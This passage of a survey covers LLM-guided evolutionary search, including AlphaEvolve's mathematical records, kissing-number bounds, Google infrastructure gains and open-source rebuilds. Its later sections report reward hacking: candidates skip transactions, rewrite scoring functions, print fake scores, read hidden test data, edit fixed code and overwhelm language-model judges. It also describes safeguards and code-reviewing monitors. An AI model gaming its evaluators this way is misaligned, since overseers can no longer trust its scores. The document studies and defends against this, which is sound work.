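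Good scores on many primes don't prove that a formula holds for all of them. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for extended reasoning, which derived the formula and a proof. The team then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google system, rewrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This pipeline failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The mathematicians checked this proof and the five-dimensional one by hand. They found that the four-dimensional set matched a published construction except in one three-dimensional slice. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, though it may have been in the language model's training data.

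People contributed more to the result on Nikodym sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space has a line through it that lies in the set, except perhaps for the point itself. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added ideas from probability and obtained smaller sets than any previously known. Tao wrote a separate paper on the proof. AlphaEvolve's construction led to a better one, but as with FunSearch's symmetric sets, people made the improvement outside the search.

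AlphaEvolve also produced solutions for hundreds of versions of the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, a related problem about random variables. The solutions looked like bell curves restricted to whole numbers. This inspired a general theorem, which Tao also wrote up.

### What hints added

A small hint could improve AlphaEvolve's results, as it did in the search for Nikodym sets. In the plane over a field with q elements, where q is the square of a prime, known Nikodym sets leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points, which is far fewer when q is large. The team then repeated the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve that q^(3/2) was possible but not how to achieve it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it eventually matched the known result.

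| Problem | Without a hint | Hint | With the hint | Best known before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest balanced sequence of +1s and −1s (higher is better) | 200 | Try multiplicative functions | 380 | 1,160 |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | No improvement | Code for Singer difference sets | 2.6390 | 2.6571 |
| Hardy–Littlewood inequality, generalizer mode (higher is better) | 1.5 | Ideas from an earlier construction | About 1.533 | 1.5675 |

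Only the hint on difference bases led to a record. A difference basis is a set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and its score is the set's size squared, divided by n. The hint was working code from an expert, so the search began from a far better solution than it had found alone. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem wrote the prompt.

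### Where the search failed

AlphaEvolve did best when the score changed smoothly. In one problem, seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 must all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so the team used the sum of (2 − distance)² over all pairs as the score. Small adjustments change this sum slightly, whereas a count of contacts would change only in jumps. AlphaEvolve brought the sum down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, whereas earlier researchers had spent months of computing on the problem. With eight cylinders, it never got below 0.003, which suggests that no solution exists but doesn't prove it.

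A near miss can also score well without leading to a solution. It is possible to place 64 points in the plane so that no eight of them form a convex octagon, but nobody has managed it with 65. AlphaEvolve searched for such a set of 65 points by minimizing the number of convex octagons. It found a set with just one, but could not get rid of it. A set with none would be a new result, though it may not exist.

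Many of the other failures were attempts to disprove conjectures. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture on networks, Crouzeix's conjecture on matrices or several conjectures about the roots of polynomials. These results do not prove the conjectures, because a search for counterexamples can only disprove them.

The team think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were "already within reach of current mathematics", where the hard part was combining standard ideas. They consider it the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The way people set up a problem can also limit the result. For one uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve's best bound was 0.3216, worse than the 0.3102 that mathematicians had announced, and the team suspect that they represented the functions in an unsuitable way.

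### Loopholes in the scoring

On the first problem the team tried, programs could output any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited errors in these estimates to get impossibly high scores. On similar problems, the team later restricted candidates to step functions with steps of a fixed width, which are much harder to exploit.

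AlphaEvolve also exploited a geometrical loophole in the problem of finding the smallest possible number of triangles in a network for each density of connections. Each candidate supplied 100 networks, which the evaluator plotted as points, with density on one axis and triangles on the other. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced the points to cut off as much of the bulge as possible, which made the area smaller than the true minimum. The team replaced the straight lines with a bound that also holds between points, and the search then converged on the correct curve.

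The team also tried using a language model as part of an evaluator. Programs had to identify a hidden function, and could ask simple questions of an inexpensive model that had been given the function. The best programs phrased their questions so that the model revealed it.

In another case, the mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve to confirm the exact range in which an inequality about polynomials holds. It could not rule out everything they expected because they had overlooked a condition in the problem, that the roots add up to zero. The corrected range led them to propose two new inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

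### Kissing numbers

The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In three dimensions, it is 12. Mathematicians know its exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, and in other dimensions they look for arrangements with more spheres.

The record for the kissing number in 11 dimensions stood at 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov found an arrangement of 592 spheres in 2022 by considering only highly symmetric arrangements. AlphaEvolve raised the record to 593. Its evaluator took a fixed number of spheres and added up how far each pair overlapped. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a theorem implied that an exact arrangement existed nearby. In Popular Science's *Human outsmarts Google DeepMind AI, solving centuries-old ‘kissing problem’*, Ganzhinov called the bound "still quite weak" and expected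 it to rise well beyond 600.

The record reached 604 spheres in 2026. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents from different owners work on open problems and can read one another's best solutions and comments. One agent started from another's arrangement of 594 spheres, which still overlapped slightly. It replaced the score with a smoother one, which cut the overlap measure from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole, and rounded them to get an exact arrangement.

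Bianchi and colleagues then set agents to extend this result, and the same technique got them to 600 spheres. All the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared 496 spheres, which suggested a hidden structure, and a search in a larger algebraic space produced the arrangement of 604. Progress accumulated across several agents, and the decisive step was recognising a pattern in the intermediate results. It is unclear how far one agent could have got alone.

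The same is true of other dimensions. *GigaEvo* describes a 2025 attempt to beat the record of 840 in 12 dimensions with an open-source evolutionary search.

*GigaEvo* (2025) tried to improve on the record of 840 spheres but did not succeed. *Structure of kissing arrangements in ℝ¹²* (2026) examined how the known arrangements of 840 fit together and found room for one more, raising the record to 841.

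In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that a system of AI agents set new records in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55. In 25 dimensions, the agents moved an entire layer of 552 spheres without changing its internal shape, which made room for one more sphere and brought the total to 197,580. A search that moves one sphere at a time would probably have missed this. Yang and colleagues conclude that an arrangement that cannot be improved under one description often can be under another. By November, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) had raised the bounds in those dimensions again.

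### How the other records have held up

By May 2026, EinsteinArena listed 15 problems. AlphaEvolve held the previous record on 13 of them, and agents had beaten nine of those records. The table combines figures from Georgiev and colleagues and Bianchi and colleagues.

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 604 |
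| Convolution close to a block (higher) | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 0.9626 |
| Convolution with a low peak (lower) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.50286 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.173077 |
| Difference bases (lower) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | None by May 2026 |

AlphaEvolve used a set of 54,265 integers for the sums and differences problem. Mathematicians later achieved a new record by returning to the older theoretical constructions.

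Some new records on the site do not add to mathematics. Bianchi and colleagues count 0.5134721 as a new best for spreading 50 points over a sphere, but Georgiev and colleagues had already listed a value from earlier work, 0.513472085, that rounds to the same figure. On another problem, agents raised the lower bound on a constant from 0.921 to 0.995, but the prime number theorem already shows that the constant is exactly 1.

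### Constructions in complexity theory

A construction can sometimes help prove that a task is hard. For many problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, computer scientists want to know whether fast algorithms can find even an approximate answer. Hardness proofs often translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one, using small structures called gadgets. A better gadget can rule out closer approximations, and because a gadget is finite, a program can search for one and check it. Georgiev and colleagues report that Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to establish new hardness results for approximating the travelling salesman problem and MAX-k-CUT, which asks how to divide a network into k parts with as many connections as possible between them.

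### Models that prove or refute conjectures directly

In 2026, reasoning models began to settle open questions without an evolutionary search. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a non-zero constant. An internal OpenAI model produced ten results on long-standing problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture.

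Like the constructions AlphaEvolve searches for, the Jacobian counterexample is an explicit object that a computer can check. But there is no obvious way to score a near miss, because a map either has a polynomial inverse or it doesn't, so an evolutionary search would have had little to guide it.

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 110 mathematical problems that researchers resolved in 2026. For 55 of them, the published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics. The collection includes Sendov's conjecture on the roots of polynomials, for which AlphaEvolve had only rediscovered known examples. Of the 85 solutions they could check by computer, 75 rest on a complete Lean proof and only 10 on an explicit object, such as a counterexample. These proportions partly reflect the collection's format. Each entry must be a single statement to prove or disprove, which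 excludes bounds that people improve a little every few months.

Search with a numerical score still has its clearest advantage on such bounds. The score can measure small gains, and a new record is useful even if nobody knows the optimum. Search suits problems especially well when the best object is large and irregular, like the function with 50,000 steps, which has no obvious pattern for a model to reason about. But which problems favor search can change. Wang and colleagues gave models 113 mostly unsolved problems, including some that ask for better bounds, and GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three solutions that were new or better than the best published result.

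## Simulated, costly and faulty evaluators, 2025 to 2026

Anyone can check a cap set or a 48-term multiplication method without knowing how the search found it, but few problems in engineering or the natural sciences allow such a check. For the rest, the search has to rely on sample measurements or a synthetic evaluator, so confidence in the gains depends mostly on later tests.

### Google's data centres and chips

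AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres did well in the simulator, on unseen workloads and on the machines themselves. The problem is a form of bin packing in which each job takes up both processor capacity and memory. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle, and engineers call this idle capacity stranded.

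The evolved rule is very short. For each machine that could run the job, it works out c, the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m, the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score makes the scheduler more likely to choose that machine. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule prefers machines where the job would use both resources in proportion. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On one with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, the score is −5.8, because the job would take half the processors and leave most of the memory waiting for jobs that may not fit.

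Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. They don't explain how they separated the rule's effect from other changes in the fleet, so the figure depends on the company's own accounting. The risk of a harmful mistake was small, however, because the rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job. Even a candidate that scored misleadingly well in the simulator could not have assigned a job to a machine unable to run it.

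For Gemini's matrix multiplication routine, or kernel, the team timed candidates on real chips rather than in a simulator. A chip multiplies large matrices in small blocks, called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and details of the compiler. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the size. Changing the tile size does not change the product, so here too a bad candidate could be slow but not wrong. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent. These figures are consistent if the kernel takes about a twentieth of the training time.

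However, the team give a single average speed-up for all kernels, which doesn't show how much faster the kernels ran on the half of the input shapes held out of the search.

AlphaEvolve's team added stricter final checks where a candidate could break something. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for attention, the main operation in most language models, and made the kernel 32 percent faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers validated the change. Design tools used later in the process independently found the same simplification, so the chip would have had it anyway.

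### Genomes, power grids and other uses

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a summary of AlphaEvolve's first year of results, with one or two figures for each use. In genomics, AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors made by DNA sequencing machines. Variant detection errors, or mistakes about where a genome differs from a reference, fell by 30 percent. This measures the accuracy of the DNA data, which the model is designed to improve. Medical benefits are still only hoped for. A director at PacBio, which makes the machines, said that better data "might enable" the discovery of hidden disease-causing mutations.

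The power-grid result is further from the physical world. Grid operators have to decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand cheaply without overloading any line. Solving this problem, known as AC optimal power flow, is slow, so Google trained a neural network to propose solutions. AlphaEvolve's changes raised the share of feasible proposals from 14 percent to more than 88 percent. A feasible solution satisfies the equations and limits in a mathematical model of the grid, but it may not be cheap. Novikov and colleagues report no test on a live grid, and infeasible proposals still need repair by slower methods.

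Some other results did reach physical equipment. AlphaEvolve found quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones, which made it possible to run molecular simulations on Willow, Google's quantum processor. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the error figure came from the chip or from a calculation. In Spanner, Google's database, a new rule for merging stored data reduced extra writes by 20 percent. FM Logistic got routes that were 10.4 percent more efficient, which saves more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year.

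These figures suggest that the method is useful well beyond mathematics. They provide little evidence about accumulation, because Novikov and colleagues do not report the number of runs or a comparison with a simpler search.

### Computer systems in simulation

Computer systems researchers commonly test new ideas in simulators before building them. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this practice makes their field well suited to evolutionary search. They tried OpenEvolve on 11 tasks. Most took a few hours, and none cost more than 20 dollars.

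One task concerned spot instances, spare machines that cloud companies sell at 60 to 90 percent below the normal price but can take back at any moment. Each time they do, the job loses time while another machine starts up. A policy must specify when to use a spot instance, when to pay full price and when to wait, without missing the job's deadline. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, keeps the job at an even pace. Whenever the job falls behind, the policy uses any available spot instance, including ones that disappear before the job has made much progress.

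By iteration 90, the search's candidate policies tracked how often spot instances had recently been available, and by iteration 180 they adjusted their safety margins to match. The best policy, from iteration 389 of 400, also waited out unstable periods when there was time to spare. In the simulator, it saved 7 percent more on average than Uniform Progress. Cheng and colleagues got better results by starting from a simple greedy policy than from Uniform Progress itself, which restricted the search because a strong starting program can be a local optimum.

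The search used 30 percent of the recorded availability patterns, and the final test used all of them, so the test was only partly new. Still, memorising those 30 percent can't explain the whole gain. The largest improvement on any pattern was 16.7 percent, so if the unseen patterns had not improved at all, the average could have risen by at most about 5 percent.

Another task produced a clear stepping stone. Some language models consist of many parts, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. To run such a model on several chips, a program must place the experts so that every chip gets about the same amount of work. A fast way is to sort the experts by load and deal them out in a zigzag. With two chips and loads of 6, 5, 4 and 3, the first chip gets 6, the second gets 5 and then 4, and the first then gets 3, so each chip has a total of 9. Dealing in the same direction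 both times would give totals of 10 and 8.

The zigzag did not help when OpenEvolve first introduced it, and the balance sometimes got worse. It helped only after later candidates used it in several stages of the algorithm, so a search that kept only immediate improvements could have discarded it. The final program took 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 19.6 for a private version from a leading AI laboratory and 540 for the public starting program.

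Cheng and colleagues present these as early results. Different students ran the case studies in parallel with different settings. For two tasks, the paper's summary table gives smaller gains than its text. This program, for example, is twice as fast in the table and five times as fast in the text. For one version of a database-scheduling task, the search rediscovered the best published algorithm, which the language model had probably seen in training.

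A more systematic follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ran three open-source systems on ten tasks, with two language models and three runs for each combination. On the spot-instance task, the published policy, Uniform Progress, had a cost of 101.7 on the paper's scale. OpenEvolve averaged 112.7 with one model and 107.4 with the other, so it did worse than the policy it had beaten two months earlier. Another system, GEPA, beat the policy, averaging 95.7. OpenEvolve may have done better in the earlier run because it had four times as many iterations, or it may have been lucky.

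The designer's choice of score can decide which program wins. For a task about reordering tables so that a language model can reuse earlier work, Cheng and colleagues first gave equal weight to the reuse rate and to 1/(1 + running time). Under that rule, cutting the running time from three seconds to one makes up for a loss of 25 percentage points in reuse. In the follow-up, the reuse rate had a weight of 0.95, so the same cut makes up for only 1.3 points.

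A simulator may also leave out something that matters. The one for placing experts represents a large system of many chips in 168 lines of code. *SIRIS* (2026) points out that errors in a simulator's scores affect both how good a candidate looks and which designs the search explores next. Cheng and colleagues recommend staged tests like AlphaEvolve's, from a rough cost model through increasingly detailed simulators to the real system.

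### Janus and tests that take days

Sometimes even one test takes too long. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the time needed to check two of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results with the time typical engineering tests take.

| What is tested | Time for one test |
|---|---|
| 48-term matrix multiplication method | 0.7 milliseconds |
| 593 spheres in 11 dimensions | 0.62 seconds |
| Light-trapping cavity, detailed simulation | about 10 hours |
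| Congestion control in a large network, simulation | 11 to 27 hours |
| Fast charging of a physical battery | about 4 days |

The usual remedy is to train a predictor on a few real results and let the search use that instead. Liu and colleagues show how this can fail, using green fluorescent protein, whose brightness scientists have measured for many variants. They trained a predictor on variants close to the natural protein and then searched further away. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9. The search had moved into a region where the predictor was wrong, and it favoured the variants whose brightness the predictor overestimated most.

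Janus keeps changing its predictors as the search moves, and never lets a prediction admit a candidate to the archive. It works as follows:

1. The language model changes a parent that has already passed the real test.
2. Several cheap predictors score the new candidate, which joins a waiting list.
3. At intervals, Janus picks a candidate from the list and runs the real test on it. The choice balances predicted quality, uncertainty and novelty.
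4. If the candidate is valid, it enters the archive and can become a parent.
5. Janus uses the real results to adjust the predictors and to decide which to trust. The language model also writes new predictors by changing old ones.

The predictors are programs too, so the language model can build knowledge of the subject into them. One test was to predict how many computers can send data at once before a network starts to lose packets. Given 12 simulations to learn from, the language model's predictor was off by half a step on average in eight new settings, compared with about two steps for the best conventional predictor. The language model could build in the fact that losses jump once traffic exceeds the network's capacity, which in the conventional predictors had to be learned from the 12 simulations.

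Janus selects predictors mainly for ranking the best candidates at the top, since only those will get a real test. Suppose four candidates have true scores of 10, 9, 2 and 1. A predictor that is always 4 points too low still ranks the best candidate first, while one that predicts 9, 10, 2 and 1 has an average error of only 0.5 points but ranks the wrong candidate first. Janus also raises or lowers each predictor's credit separately in different regions of the search, according to how well the candidates it recommended did in the real test.

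On five design tasks, Janus reached 99 percent of the improvement achieved by an otherwise similar search without predictors, while using 59.1 percent fewer real tests on average. If each test took four days on one battery, a search that needed 100 tests would need about 41, taking 164 days instead of 400. A "real" test in these experiments is the resource-intensive reference test, which for the battery task runs in a battery simulator, PyBaMM, so a candidate could still exploit the simulator's flaws.

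As in AlphaEvolve, each candidate needs a real test before it can become a parent, so the predictors avoid tests of weak candidates but can't shorten a chain of successive improvements. They may also score a stepping stone to better candidates too low for it to be tested, though the weight on novelty and uncertainty gives unusual candidates some chance of a test.

### Language models as judges of hypotheses

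No program can compute whether a new hypothesis in biology is right, and laboratory tests are slow, so Google's AI co-scientist has language models judge hypotheses before anyone tests them. The system "iteratively generates, debates, and evolves" hypotheses (Google DeepMind, 2026). To rank them, a language model compares them two at a time, and the winner of each comparison gains rating points, as in chess. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) announced the system, and *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Costa and colleagues, 2026) presented the full study in Nature.

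A hypothesis gets a high rating when the judge keeps preferring it. If the judge has a consistent bias, for example towards familiar ideas or detailed explanations, more comparisons will make the ranking more stable but not more accurate. By contrast, Novikov and colleagues argue that AlphaEvolve can keep evolving for many steps because its evaluators run code.

Laboratory tests have supported some of the hypotheses. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* summarises three cases:

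- **Leukaemia.** The system proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. Some of them killed cancer cells selectively in the laboratory, at concentrations that patients could receive.
- **Liver fibrosis.** It ranked targets for drugs against scarring of the liver, and some of them reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells.
- **Gene transfer.** It proposed a mechanism by which bacteria pass on genes involved in antibiotic resistance. A team at Imperial College had already found the mechanism but had not yet published it.

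The last case attracted headlines such as PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. Researchers had already solved that mystery, but the system couldn't look up their answer. This makes the case a good test, although it is only one case and earlier papers may have pointed towards the answer. The other two cases show that some of the system's suggestions work in cells. To find out whether the system ranks hypotheses well, researchers would also need to test low-ranked ones and see whether they fail more often.

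Tests on cells in a dish are also a kind of synthetic evaluator, since many drugs that work there fail in patients. According to Nature Asia, treatments proposed by Robin, a similar system described in the same journal on the same day, would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Both papers call for better access to negative and unpublished results, according to Clinical Laboratory International. This access matters especially for a language-model judge, because scientific papers mostly report what worked, so the model's training data contains few accounts of plausible ideas that failed.

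*Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a test environment for AI agents, describes an agent trained partly on rewards from a language-model judge. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge and caused it to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this.

### One transaction in a hundred

Evaluators that run code can contain equally simple mistakes. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, found one while studying how to divide a budget between more runs and longer ones. They ran OpenEvolve and two newer search strategies, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on the database-scheduling task that Cheng and colleagues had introduced to the field.

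When two database transactions, such as payments or orders, need the same data, one may have to wait for the other. A good schedule orders transactions to reduce this waiting. The evaluator gives each program three workloads of 100 transactions and measures the makespan, the time needed to finish the schedules. The score is 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), so a makespan of 227 gives a score of 4,386.

The evaluator also checks that each schedule is valid, but it checks only the transactions that appear in the schedule. A schedule with just one transaction therefore passes, and it finishes very quickly. Requiring 100 entries would have prevented this. The best program from each strategy did the following.

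| Strategy | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's program ran one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99. It scored about four times as high as any earlier result, a jump large enough to make people check the code. OpenEvolve's program left out about 45 transactions in one workload and scored 13 percent higher than EvoX's best program. This is more worrying, because a gain of that size looks like ordinary progress. EvoX's best program scored lowest of the three and was the only one that did not skip transactions.

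Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the one-transaction trick, but they also distort its average. AdaEvolve's runs scored 4,766 on average, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If those two runs each scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, and AdaEvolve would fall from first place to last without them. Oved and colleagues kept all the programs in their results so that the scores stayed comparable with earlier work. Other scores from the same evaluator could be inflated in the same way, which can be checked by counting the transactions.

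### Flaws in other shared evaluators

Many research teams use the same evaluators to compare their systems, so one flaw can affect a series of papers. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) corrected several of these evaluators while testing their system, in which a coding agent directs the search. They found three kinds of flaw.

Programs can score highly with invalid output if the evaluator doesn't check for it. In one task, a program must remove the noise from a signal. A candidate that returned only two samples scored 0.926 because the evaluator never checked the length. In the table-reordering task, a candidate discarded the table and returned one long row repeatedly. Every row after the first matched the one before it exactly, which raised the score to 0.994, compared with 0.737 for the best valid program.

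If the candidate and the scoring code run in the same process, the candidate can change how the score is computed. In the signal task, one candidate replaced the correlation function with one that always returned a billion. Another printed a score of a billion and stopped, and the evaluator passed that number on.

The task of placing experts on chips tests each program on workloads that should be hidden from it. Some candidates read the file containing these workloads, which raised their balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. The researchers tried blocking certain words in the code, but a program can construct a file name that does not appear in its code. Other candidates printed the data they received, the evaluator returned the printout as feedback, and later candidates had the answers written into their code. The overall score rose from 0.153 to 0.201.

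In this last case, the exploit was built up in steps. The first program printed the data, which gained nothing itself but made the later cheating possible. An archive or shared memory that preserves useful stepping stones will also preserve ones like this.

A scoring formula can still be flawed after a faulty check is corrected. After Farahbakhsh and colleagues enforced the length of the signal, the five systems they compared scored between 0.7286 and 0.7948. All five scored higher than the exact noise-free signal, which is the right answer and scores 0.727, because the formula rewards smooth output and the true signal is not perfectly smooth. A higher score on this task therefore no longer means a better solution. The researchers left the formula unchanged to keep their scores comparable with earlier ones.

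Their list does not include the missing transactions that Oved and colleagues found, even though they used a task of the same name. They did not attempt a full audit, and more flaws probably remain.

### Why more search finds more flaws

A search keeps the candidate with the highest score, but a score can be high because the candidate is good or because the evaluator made an error. Scoring more candidates gives more chances for a large error. Suppose all candidates are equally good, and the evaluator adds a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score among 100 candidates will then be about 2.5 points too high on average, and among 10,000 about 3.9 points.

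Random errors of this kind grow slowly, and measuring the winner again exposes them. Exploits are harder to contain because they can score far higher than any legitimate candidate could. In the scheduling task, 2 of 40 runs found the one-transaction trick, which suggests that each run has a 5 percent chance of finding it. At that rate, the chance that at least one run finds it is 14 percent with three runs and 87 percent with 40. Oved and colleagues see this as an argument for using more runs, since a small study can miss a flaw that is still there.

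Longer runs have a similar effect. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the study of which parts of a language model's stored context to delete, describes two exploits. In two of four early runs, the best program scored 95.6, the same as a model that deletes nothing, because it had lost the step that cuts the context to the required size. The evaluator did not check for that step. In a much longer run, a promising new kind of policy appeared at iteration 1073, but by iteration 1264 the top program had changed code that was supposed to stay fixed. The researchers reported the earlier program instead, which the search had since discarded.

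Evolutionary search makes an exploit more damaging because a high-scoring exploit becomes a parent. Under FunSearch's exponential selection rule, with a temperature of 1,000 points, the program that scored 21,277 would be about 20 million times as likely to be chosen as the legitimate one that scored 4,386. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit can spread through the whole population and make the rest of the search meaningless. Independent sampling is less affected because, although an exploit may still win, the other samples do not descend from it.

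### Safeguards

Different safeguards stop different flaws, so one alone is rarely enough.

| Safeguard | Flaws it can stop | Flaws it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the output is complete | Skipped transactions, shortened signals | A score that rewards the wrong thing |
| Compute the score in a separate process | Rewritten scoring functions, printed scores | Incomplete output |
| Hide the test data and the candidate's printed output | Copied answers | Incomplete output |
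| Test the winner on new workloads | Rules that fit only the old workloads | Exploits that work on any workload |
| Have a second model read the code | Code that plainly avoids the task | Subtle tricks in large programs |

Testing on new workloads is the most common of these, and it was right for Google's scheduler. But the program that ran one transaction in a hundred would score just as well on new workloads, because the same evaluator would accept the same trick. Only a different test can reveal such an exploit, and trying to use the program would reveal it immediately.

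Farahbakhsh and colleagues use the first three safeguards together. Their server runs each candidate in a separate container, normally without network access. It passes only the proposed solution to the scoring process and withholds anything the candidate prints. This protects the evaluator more firmly than instructions do. OpenEvolve, by contrast, does not enforce the markers around editable code when it applies an edit, and its default prompt does not mention them.

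*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* presents Vesper, a system in which a second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the evaluator and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged candidates can't become parents, so a false alarm could remove a program that would have led to better ones. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting this kind of cheating, GPT-5 acting as a reviewer raised one false alarm on clear programming problems and missed no exploit that the researchers knew of. But the benchmark's problems are short and well defined, and other studies have found language-model reviewers less reliable on larger programs.

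A check that takes less work is to calculate the best possible score in advance. The evaluator's designer can run it on a known correct answer, as with the noise-free signal, and treat any higher score as a probable exploit. In scheduling, no order of the transactions can finish in less time than the longest single transaction takes. In the cache study, a policy that deletes much of the context should not match the uncompressed model exactly, so the score of 95.6 was a reason to read the code.

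## Open-source systems and training during the search, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve but did not release it. Researchers elsewhere rebuilt the system from the description. Some then changed how the search chooses parents and models, and others trained the language model during the search.

### OpenEvolve

*OpenEvolve* (2025) is a direct copy of AlphaEvolve that uses the same search-and-replace edits and the same kind of archive. It was announced on 20 May 2025, six days after the original.

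Novikov and colleagues did not report the size of AlphaEvolve's archive, so OpenEvolve set its own default of about 70 programs. *ThetaEvolve* tests the effect of archive size with a small language model. For about the first 20,000 proposals, the search progressed faster with a small archive because it returned to its best programs more often. After that, the search with the small archive improved little, while the search with an archive of 10,000 programs kept improving. A short test can therefore overstate how well a small archive would perform in a long search.

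OpenEvolve keeps the balance between new ideas and refinement fixed throughout a run. According to *AdaEvolve* (2026), OpenEvolve does not converge on the 26-circle task unless a person stops it after 100 iterations and restarts it with settings for refinement.

### ShinkaEvolve

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), a system built at Sakana AI, changes three parts of the loop to reduce the number of candidates a search needs.

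**Choice of parents.** A program's chance of being chosen as a parent is proportional to s/(1 + N), where N is the number of children it already has. The value s rises with the program's score from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 at the median score. A strong program with s = 0.9 and eight children has a weight of 0.1, while a median program with no children has a weight of 0.5. The search therefore picks a good program less often after trying many changes to it.

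**Rejection of near-duplicates.** Language models often propose almost the same program again. Before running a candidate, ShinkaEvolve uses an embedding model to turn the candidate's editable code into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. It compares this list with those of the other programs on the island. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95 (the maximum is 1), a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. If it is not, ShinkaEvolve discards the candidate. This avoids running the program, but the model call that produced it has already been made.

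**Choice among models.** ShinkaEvolve uses several language models and learns during the run which ones help. It treats this as a bandit problem, like finding the best slot machine while playing, and favours models that have done well while still trying rarely used ones. The reward for a candidate that scores g points more than both its parent and the starting program is exp(g) − 1, and zero otherwise. One gain of 2 points gives a reward of 6.4, while two gains of 1 point give 3.4 in total, so the rule favours models that occasionally make large improvements.

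ShinkaEvolve reached its record score on the 26-circle task within 150 generations. The winning program starts from a spiral of circles and alternates between precise local optimisation and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse layout to escape a local optimum. Some of the intermediate steps towards the record were therefore layouts produced within a single candidate program's run, as in AlphaEvolve's search mode.

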